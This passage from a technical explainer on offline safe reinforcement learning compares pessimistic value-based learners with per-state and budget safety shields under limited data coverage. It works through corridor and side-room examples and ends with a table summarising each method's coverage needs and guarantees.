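
The last row shows that long tasks are hard for shields because all ten corridors have to share one margin of 0.05. A learner comparing two ten-step routes, one with a reward of 1 per step and the other with 0.5, still needs only eight trips per corridor, because the difference in total reward has grown to 5.

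A learner is also less sensitive than a shield to small margins. If two actions have nearly equal value, choosing the worse one loses almost no value. But if the best policy's violation probability is exactly θ, usually no finite amount of data will be enough for a shield to approve it, and the agent may then have to use a much worse policy.

A budget shield softens this effect by allowing a policy part of the time. After 36 clean trips, B's worst-case violation probability is still 9.7 percent. The robot may nevertheless take B in about 51 percent of episodes and A in the rest, because 51 percent of 9.7 percent is about 5 percent. A per-state shield would block B completely until the 72nd trip.

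More generally, let g be the difference between θ and the safest policy's worst-case violation probability. If the comparator is safe but its total uncertainty doesn't fit into its margin, the agent can choose at random, once at the start, between the comparator and the safest policy. It needs to choose the safest policy with probability at most

U / (U + g)

So the return also falls gradually as U grows. The near-optimality theorem has a similar fraction, with the largest error over all pairs instead of U.

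### Single-policy coverage can be enough

Because U depends only on where the comparator goes, a shield can leave a good policy alone even if the dataset has no information about most other behavior. To estimate how much data this takes, suppose that each pair has at most k possible next states and that the comparator always takes the same action in a given state. The diameter of a pair's set is then at most k times the Hoeffding radius. With n transitions in the dataset, a pair occurs about n·μ(s,a) times, and the calculation for pessimistic value iteration carries over. U fits into a margin m once n is of the order

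S·C·H²·k² / m²

where C is the coverage coefficient for the comparator, apart from constants and logarithms. The dependence on S and C is the same as for a learner, and the margin takes the place of the tolerated loss ε. For 100 states, C = 2, ten steps, two possible next states and a margin of 0.05, the formula gives 32 million transitions. Halving the margin would quadruple that number.

Research on offline learning with constraints also relies on a margin. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) requires that some policy meet every constraint with room to spare, known as Slater's condition. The paper argues that no offline algorithm can guarantee zero violations without this condition. Its method tightens the constraints slightly so that estimation errors don't cause violations. The extra loss of reward is proportional to the tightening divided by the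 margin.

*Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) combines a margin with an assumption about a single optimal policy that meets the constraints. Each paper's method produces one policy, whereas a shield has to handle any policy an agent might try. But both papers support the conclusion that data about one good policy can be enough if there is some margin.

### Allowing every safe policy takes far more

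A maximally permissive shield would have to leave every safe policy alone, and this can be impossible even with a perfect model. Heck and colleagues prove this with an example that works like this. A robot enters one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a safe action and a fatal one, and θ is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms, whether left or right, is just within the threshold. But a shield that allows both of these policies must also allow a third, which takes the fatal action in both rooms and always ends in a violation. The robot enters only one room per episode, and in that room the third policy behaves exactly like one of the first two.

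The budget shield avoids this by requiring more information from the robot, which has to assign a budget to each room before it knows which one it will enter. It can give one room a budget of 1 and the other 0, but it can't give both 1. The robot can therefore follow either of the two safe policies, as long as it commits to one in advance.

Heck and colleagues propose a weaker goal, saturation, for shields that don't receive such commitments. A saturated shield is safe but would become unsafe if it allowed any other policy. A problem usually has many saturated shields, and any one of them may exclude the comparator. A shield can therefore block a good policy in a way that more data wouldn't fix.

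Limited data are a second obstacle. The shield can leave every policy with a margin of at least m unchanged only if U is at most m for all of them. The dataset must then cover every pair that any of these policies visits with more than a small probability, which is close to full coverage.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues collect this kind of data by using a simulator to sample every state-action pair between 10 and 20,000 times. With more samples, their shield allows policies with higher rewards and approaches the results of a shield built from the true model. With too few samples, they couldn't construct a shield for one version of Pacman, because even the safest policy's worst-case risk was above the threshold. These results don't show how the shield performs with data from one good policy.

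### A state that no one has sampled

The two shields differ most when the comparator occasionally reaches a state without data. Suppose a task has ten steps with rewards between 0 and 1, θ is 0.05, and the comparator's true violation probability is 4 percent. With probability 0.001, the comparator slips into a side room where no action has been tried and any action could lead to an unsafe state. All other transition probabilities, including the chance of slipping, are known exactly.

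A pessimistic learner gives the side room a value of 0. It can miss at most 10 units of reward there, so it loses at most 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 relative to the comparator, out of a possible return of 10.

In the worst case for the budget shield, every visit to the side room ends in a violation. This raises the comparator's violation probability to at most 4.1 percent, which is still within θ. The agent can assign the room a budget of 1, which allows every action there, and still have about 4.9 percent for everything else.

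No action in the room passes the per-state shield, because each has a worst-case violation probability of nearly 100 percent. This one room breaks the assumption in Galesloot and colleagues' theorem that every state has an action that passes, even though it hardly affects the risk from the start state.

In practice, their fallback would allow every action in the room, so the comparator could continue. But if the dataset contained one safe trial of some other action, the Clopper-Pearson interval would put that action's worst-case probability of safety at 2.5 percent. With a fallback margin of 0.01, which Galesloot and colleagues use for Pacman, the shield would then force the agent to take that action. The agent would still lose at most 0.01 in reward, because it is so rarely in the room. It would mainly lose the guarantee for what it does there.

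The example favors the budget shield less if the chance of slipping must also be estimated. In 2,000 recorded trips, there is a 14 percent chance that none enters the side room. If none does, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the slipping probability is 0.18 percent, well within the comparator's margin of 1 percentage point. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 3 percent, which exceeds that margin.

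The number of such rooms also matters. If the comparator passed 100 places where it could slip into an unsampled room, it would do so in 9.5 percent of episodes. The budget shield would then have to restrict the comparator, and the bound on the learner's loss would rise to almost 1. In a large environment, rare states can together take up much of an agent's time, even if each one is negligible.

### The methods side by side

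The table lists what each method needs in order to preserve a good policy and what it tends to discard otherwise.

| Method | Untried pair | Coverage needed | Guarantee | What it can discard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic value iteration | Gets the lowest value | Pairs that one good policy visits | Small loss relative to any well-covered policy | Good actions with few trials |
| CQL | Value falls without limit in a table | In theory, every action in each recorded state | Doesn't overestimate its policy's value on average | Good actions with a small share of the data, however many trials they have |
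| Support filter | Removed | The good policy's pairs, each above a minimum share | Close to the best policy within the remaining pairs | Every action below the minimum |
| MOReL | Leads to HALT unless the model's prediction is known to be accurate | An accurate model of the pairs that a good policy visits | Loss depends on model error and on how soon the policy meets an unknown pair | Good routes that begin with an unknown pair |
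| Pessimistic value iteration, linear features | Penalty depends on similar pairs | Feature directions of one good policy | As in the first row, if the features are right | Good actions with unusual features |
| Per-state shield, fixed dataset | Blocked if the graph allows serious danger | Enough certainty in every state the good policy can reach | Each allowed action has a sufficiently safe continuation | Safe actions with too few trials |
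| Invariant-set shield, linear features | Judged by similar pairs | Feature directions that matter for staying in the set, in separate certification data | Some policy stays in the set for H steps with probability 1 − θ | Safe states and actions that it can't certify |
| Per-state shield, updated during learning | Usually blocked once another action has data | Whatever the agent's own exploration provides | None that covers the random exploration | Better routes that the agent has hardly explored |
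| Budget shield | Allowed if the remaining budget covers the worst case | Total uncertainty along the good policy's path within its margin | Total violation probability of at most θ | Part of the good policy's return |

*The guarantees hold with high probability and under each method's own assumptions. The coverage entries for the per-state shield with a fixed dataset and for the budget shield follow from the derivation above.*

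### Where learners and shields both fail

Both approaches discard some good behavior even though the dataset contains enough evidence for it. In the earlier example of 1,000 safe trips through 500 rarely visited states, the intermediate states have diameters close to 1, so U is also about 1 or more. A pessimistic learner with a penalty for each pair therefore gives the first action a value near 0, and the shield blocks the same action.

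Both approaches also depend on the sets containing the true model. If the transition graph leaves out a real danger, or if the environment changes after data collection, a worst-case value can be too high. The learner may then choose a bad action, and the shield may allow a dangerous one. More data from the old environment would narrow the intervals around the wrong probabilities and make the problem worse.

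The remaining failure comes from the data. If corridor B is closed and the untried corridor C is safe with a reward of 1, the learner and the per-state shield both keep the robot in A, and it loses 0.5. The data would look the same if C always ended in a stairwell. Jin and colleagues call this part of the loss intrinsic uncertainty and prove that no algorithm can eliminate it. The same failure occurs if the best route begins with an untried state-action pair, even when the data cover every later step.

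The budget shield still lets the robot take corridor C in up to 5 percent of episodes. Corridor A is certain to be safe, so the total risk would stay within θ even if every trip through C ended in a violation. In a repeated task, a robot that used the full allowance would make 72 trips through C in about 1,440 episodes. If none ended in a violation, the shield could then allow C without restriction. But a pessimistic learner would never use the allowance, because it assigns C a value of 0 and A a value of 0.5.
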